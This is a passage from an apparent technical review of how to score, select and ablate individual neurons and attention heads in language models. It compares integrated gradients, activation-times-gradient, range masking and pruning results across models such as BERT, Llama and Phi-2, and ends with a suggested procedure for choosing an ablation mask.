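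Song and colleagues compared the signed and absolute rankings on the TruthfulQA question set, scoring answers by BLEU, which measures how closely their wording matches reference answers. Llama-3-8B scored 26.5 when intact. With 10 percent of its neurons and heads switched off, it scored 20.7 under the signed ranking and 18.4 under the absolute one. With half of them off, it scored 4.2 and 10.1 respectively. Removing a few opposing neurons may therefore do little harm, but removing most of them does a great deal of harm. On Phi-2, by contrast, the two rankings were close at moderate levels, and the signed one was better when 80 or 90 percent of the units were off.

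The researcher also has to choose between selecting a fixed number of neurons and selecting every neuron above a threshold score. A threshold at a fifth of the highest score adapts to how concentrated the scores are. It selects two of five neurons that score 10, 9, 1, 1 and 1, but all five if they score 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2. Thresholds can make tasks harder to compare, because they may select far more neurons for one task than for another. A fixed percentage makes the sets equal in size, even if one behaviour depends on more neurons than another.

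With many prompts, researchers either average the scores or count how often each neuron ranks high. Counting prevents one prompt with extreme scores from deciding the selection, but it drops neurons that matter greatly on only a few prompts. Requiring neurons to rank high on many prompts can leave almost none. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the neurons that ranked in the top 10 percent on at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4 percent of a typical prompt's top-ranked neurons. When the requirement was 85 percent of prompts, that share was practically zero.

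The evidence is mixed on whether to rank neurons globally or within each layer. On Phi-2, Song and colleagues always got better answers by keeping the same percentage of neurons in every layer than by applying one threshold to the whole model. But their score includes a term that varies in size between layers, so scores from different layers are not comparable. Activation times gradient estimates the change in the target whatever the layer, so a global ranking is reasonable. Eswar and colleagues' layer-matched controls suggest that equal percentages can discard useful information. In Llama, most of the advantage of integrated gradients over random pruning came from how the method divided the removals among layers.

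### Knowledge neurons and their critics

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) made the best-known early attempt to select and edit neurons. They looked for the neurons in BERT that express a fact, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. They wrote several prompts for each fact with the answer left blank, and scored the MLP neurons by integrated gradients of the right answer's probability. For each prompt, they kept neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. They then kept only the neurons that passed on a large share of the prompts, which should exclude those that respond to a particular wording.

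This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average. Dai and colleagues adjusted the required share of prompts until the average was between two and five, so we can learn little from it about how BERT stores facts. The overlaps between facts are more informative. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts of different kinds.

Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. Zeroing a comparison group of neurons with high activations lowered the probability by only 1.5 percent. Dai and colleagues used random neurons as a control only when they tried to replace facts. They subtracted the old answer's embedding from each selected neuron's output vector and added eight times the new answer's embedding. This changed the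 model's answer in 48.5 percent of cases and produced the intended new answer in 34.4 percent. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7 percent of answers and never produced the intended one.

They also tried to erase whole types of fact by zeroing the output vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often for each type. Perplexity rose by 107 percent on places of birth when that type was targeted, compared with 1 percent on other types of fact. For work locations, it rose by 141 percent, compared with 10 percent on the others. These tests had no random control, but general damage to the model would not easily explain why perplexity rose so much more on the targeted facts.

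A 29 percent fall in probability may not change the answer. A probability of 0.6 would fall to about 0.43, which may still be the highest. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) objects on similar grounds to treating a change in probability as a measure of stored knowledge. It reports that edits to knowledge neurons had a reliability of only 1.66 to 47.86 percent. It also finds that the same method locates grammar as readily as facts. Modifying two neurons could significantly change whether the model preferred a singular or plural determiner, and these neurons were in the same upper layers as those for facts. The selected neurons affect the output, but that doesn't show that they store a fact.

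### Suppressing legal reasoning

In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) selected much larger sets. They used seven models and seven tasks, three on legal questions and one each on mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. They scored each unit by its activation times the gradient of the right answer's probability, averaged over training examples. They then zeroed the top 0.5 percent of units and measured performance on separate test examples.

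The units include parts of the attention layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 0.5 percent is 5,570 units, which matches a total that counts every number in the queries, keys and values, plus two numbers per MLP neuron. The highest-scoring units were concentrated in the queries and keys, so the Llama results are more informative about attention than about neurons.

The table gives the accuracy on LexGLUE, a set of five-option questions about US court decisions, when the units come from that task. The last column gives the share of selected units that were in the top 0.5 percent for all seven tasks.

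| Model | Intact (%) | Selected units zeroed (%) | Random units zeroed (%) | Shared by all tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.8 | 0.2 | 65.0 | 6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8 | 0.2 | 71.0 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.3 | 7.2 | 62.6 | 14 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.8 | 1.4 | 37.4 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.0 | 15.0 | 46.6 | 0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 48.8 | 4.2 | 60.8 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 37 |

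The selected units clearly matter more than random ones, but the results are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, accuracy fell far below the 20 percent expected from guessing. A model that had lost only its legal knowledge would still pick the right option about one time in five, so a score near zero suggests that the model no longer answers in the required form.

The other is that the random control, which zeroes randomly chosen units, moved scores by more than ten points in 20 of the 49 combinations of model and task, often upwards, although Onami and colleagues describe performance under it as almost unchanged. Legal reasoning scores rose by 10 to 27 points in five models, and zeroing random units is unlikely to have improved the reasoning itself. The scores probably depend heavily on how the models format their answers, which even a small disturbance can change.

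The selected units often affected other tasks too. In both Qwen models, zeroing the units for one task reduced performance on nearly all tasks to almost zero. Onami and colleagues then zeroed each task's units again, leaving out those that all seven tasks shared. In all seven models, this mostly limited the damage to the task the units were selected for. Only 6 percent of the Qwen units were shared, so a few hundred units probably caused most of the damage to other tasks.

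Removing shared units therefore helps with selection, but it doesn't show that the remaining units are specific to law. The tasks also differ in language, length and answer format, so a remaining unit might instead handle Chinese text or multiple-choice letters. Asking the same legal questions in a different format would help to separate these explanations. The three legal tasks did share more units with one another, and their scores showed a weak tendency to fall together, although they cover China, the United States and Switzerland.

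### How much the damage spreads

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured the spread more systematically, on actual MLP neurons. It used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the task with John and Mary, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard school science questions. For each task, the researchers scored the neurons on 1,000 prompts and kept those in the top 10 percent on at least half of the prompts. The resulting sets for Gemma-2-2B averaged 2,242 neurons, about 1 percent of the total. The researchers then zeroed each set and tested the model on 200 new prompts.

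They define necessity as

(accuracy with a random set zeroed − accuracy with the selected set zeroed) / accuracy of the intact model,

where the random set has the same number of neurons. The specificity gap compares a task's own set with the sets for the other five tasks. It is the loss of accuracy from zeroing the task's own set, minus the average loss on the same task from zeroing the others. The table gives averages over models and tasks, with the gap in percentage points.

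| Units | Score | Necessity | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

Zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy more than zeroing random neurons did, by about half of the model's original accuracy. Zeroing the neurons selected for a task also hurt that task much more than zeroing those selected for other tasks. Heads and MLP blocks selected by integrated gradients were just as necessary, but zeroing one task's set hurt another task about as much as zeroing the other task's own set. Neurons are therefore a better choice than whole blocks for a researcher who wants to affect one behaviour.

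Zeroing a task's neurons still substantially lowers accuracy on other tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing a task's own neurons removed all accuracy on addition and 55 to 72 percent of it on the colour and science questions. Zeroing another task's neurons removed 26 to 31 percent. The averages also don't show that zeroing the selected neurons left accuracy unchanged on the task with John and Mary and had little effect on Boolean logic. The neurons that recur across sentences about John and Mary may handle what the sentences have in common, while those that pick out the right name change from one sentence to the next.

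The random sets in this experiment did not have the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected sets, so some of the necessity could come from the choice of layers, as it did in Eswar and colleagues' pruning tests. The specificity gap is stronger evidence, because the comparison sets come from the same scoring method and are probably distributed more similarly across layers. The selected sets are not unique, since those from integrated gradients and RelP were about equally necessary but had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.16.

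### What to write in place of the activation

Zeroing a neuron everywhere is the same as deleting it. Mean ablation replaces the neuron's contribution to the residual stream with a constant vector, so a researcher can still delete the neuron by adding that vector to the layer's output. In the comparison above, zero and mean ablation identified the same sets as necessary, but mean ablation did less damage to other tasks relative to its damage to the intended task. A value from a reference prompt is less suitable for a permanent edit, because a deployed model receives prompts with no matching reference.

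Another option is to change the activation only when it falls in a certain range. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this, called NeuronLens, in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They argue that one neuron often responds to several concepts but tends to have different activations for each. For a given class of text, they calculate the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activation, then set the activation to zero only if it is within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean.

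They use "neurons" to mean coordinates of the residual stream near the end of the model, which they rank by activation. The results therefore don't directly apply to MLP neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, they masked 30 percent of the coordinates, or about 920. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they tried to make the model fail on one class of text. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 7.0 before masking.

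| Dataset | Masking | Target class | Other classes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | Always | −93.4 | −66.0 | 12.8 |
| News topics | Within the range | −93.5 | −48.4 | 8.0 |
| Emotions | Always | −79.5 | −69.6 | 11.6 |
| Emotions | Within the range | −79.7 | −59.4 | 8.1 |
| Encyclopedia categories | Always | −99.2 | −91.2 | 12.2 |
| Encyclopedia categories | Within the range | −98.6 | −66.3 | 7.9 |

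Range masking cut accuracy on the target class by as much as full masking did but raised perplexity only about a fifth as much. The equal drop in accuracy follows from the method, because if activations are normally distributed, 98.8 percent of those on the target class lie within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean, and the two masks are almost the same on that class. The smaller rise in perplexity depends on other text having different activations.

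For classification, the activations of different classes were often too close for the range to separate them. If another class has the same spread and its mean is one standard deviation away, 93 percent of its activations still fall in the range. The means have to be 2.5 standard deviations apart before half fall outside it. This may be why accuracy on the other classes in Llama still fell by 48 to 66 points. Range masking was more selective in a version of GPT-2 trained for the classification tasks. On encyclopedia categories, accuracy fell by 78 points on the target class and 1.5 on the others, compared with 81 and 15 under full masking. The main tests did not include random coordinates, so they show the benefit of the range more clearly than the quality of the selection.

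Haider and colleagues also varied the value they wrote in. The table gives the increase in perplexity.

| Change to the activation | Always | Within the range |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 4.6 to 5.8 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Replace with a mean | 7.4 to 8.8 | below 0.7 |
| Scale down | 2.9 to 3.7 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Scale down according to distance from the class mean | – | 0.4 to 0.6 |

Replacing every activation with a mean did more harm than zeroing it, the opposite of what one might expect from the results on MLP neurons. The choice of texts used to compute the mean probably matters. An average over the target class would put that class's typical value into every other text, while an average over sentences of the same form preserves what they have in common. A range mask saves no computation on the neuron it applies to, because the model must compute the activation before it can check the range.

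### Skipping neurons to save computation

At MLSys 2026, Song and colleagues presented the clearest recent use of scores for the second aim, removing what the model can do without. Their method chooses a new set of neurons and attention heads to skip in each forward pass. In older models, many neurons had an activation of exactly zero, so skipping them didn't change the output. Llama-3 and similar models have almost no such neurons, so skipping always changes the output, and the method has to use the scores to find the neurons that are least harmful to skip.

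The method starts from activation times gradient and adds a correction for dependence between layers. Skipping a neuron changes the scores in later layers, and so may change which neurons the method should skip there. Song and colleagues derive an upper bound on the resulting error and add about half of that bound to each score:

corrected score = x_i g_i + ½ |x_i| √(Σ_k g_k²),

where x_i is the neuron's activation, g_i is the gradient with respect to it, and the sum covers the neurons of its layer. They chose the factor of one half after measuring the error on Phi-2, where its average was 0.467 of the bound. The correction needs no extra passes. It doesn't address dependence between neurons in the same layer.

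The table gives BLEU scores on TruthfulQA for Llama-3-8B, which scored 26.5 when intact.

| Neurons and heads kept (%) | Activation size | Absolute activation × gradient | Signed activation × gradient | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 15.0 | 18.4 | 20.7 | 29.3 |
| 70 | 18.7 | 18.1 | 6.4 | 26.9 |
| 50 | 13.6 | 10.1 | 4.2 | 24.5 |
| 40 | 12.0 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 21.7 |
| 30 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 11.8 |

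The corrected score did much better than the others, but the theory behind it is doubtful. The derivation relies on the claim that the scores in each layer sum to the same total, which is not true of nonlinear layers in general. For example, if an earlier neuron's value is x, a later neuron's value is x², and the target equals the later value, then at x = 1 the earlier neuron scores 2 and the later one scores 1.

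The correction is also surprisingly large. Phi-2 has 10,240 neurons per layer, so a typical gradient is about a hundredth of the square root in the formula. For a typical neuron, the correction is therefore about 50 times as large as the original score, and ranking neurons within a layer by the corrected score should give nearly the same order as ranking them by activation size. Yet activation size alone did far worse in the experiments. The difference may come from a few neurons with unusually large gradients, or from how the researchers applied the other rankings. Comparing all the scores using the same per-layer selection, and also testing the effect of skipping neurons at random, would help settle this.

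The reported loss of less than 5 percent means fewer than five BLEU points. With 60 percent of neurons and heads skipped, Llama's BLEU score fell from 26.5 to 21.7, a drop of 18 percent. The time to load the model and complete one pass fell from 6.2 to 4.3 seconds. With 40 percent skipped, it fell only to 6.1 seconds. Computing gradients for every token would take more time than skipping saves, so Song and colleagues propose training a small network to predict which neurons to keep. Their accuracy tests seem to use the gradient-based scores directly, so accuracy could be lower with the predictor.

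### A procedure for choosing the mask

The following steps have some support from experiments, though nobody has tested the whole sequence together.

1. Choose a target that covers the behaviour itself. For a reasoning model, this means scoring the working as well as the answer, since Mishra's smaller models lost much more accuracy when answer scores decided which heads to remove.
2. Score neurons with integrated gradients, and select more candidates than the final set needs. On Llama-3.1-8B, Arora and colleagues found that small sets of neurons chosen this way preserved behaviour better than those chosen by plain gradients.
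3. To suppress a behaviour, take the highest signed scores. To prune heavily, start with the lowest absolute scores, which preserved far more of Llama's performance than signed scores with half the units off, and rescore after each batch.
4. When suppressing one behaviour, remove candidates that also rank high on unrelated tasks. This step limited most of the damage to the intended task in Onami and colleagues' experiments.
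5. Ablate the remaining set together, then restore its members one at a time. Single ablations would have discarded the six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found.
6. Replace activations with their mean over prompts of the same form, which gave larger specificity gaps than zero. If the neuron can stay in the model, also try masking within a range, and check the effect on MLP neurons, because the published gains are for residual-stream coordinates.
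7. Compare the result with several random sets that have the same number of neurons in each layer, and with sets selected for other tasks. In Eswar and colleagues' refusal experiment, the layer-matched sets helped to separate the choice of neurons from the choice of layers.
8. Read the model's answers as well as the accuracy figures. A multiple-choice score far below chance, like those on the legal questions, probably means that the model has stopped answering properly.
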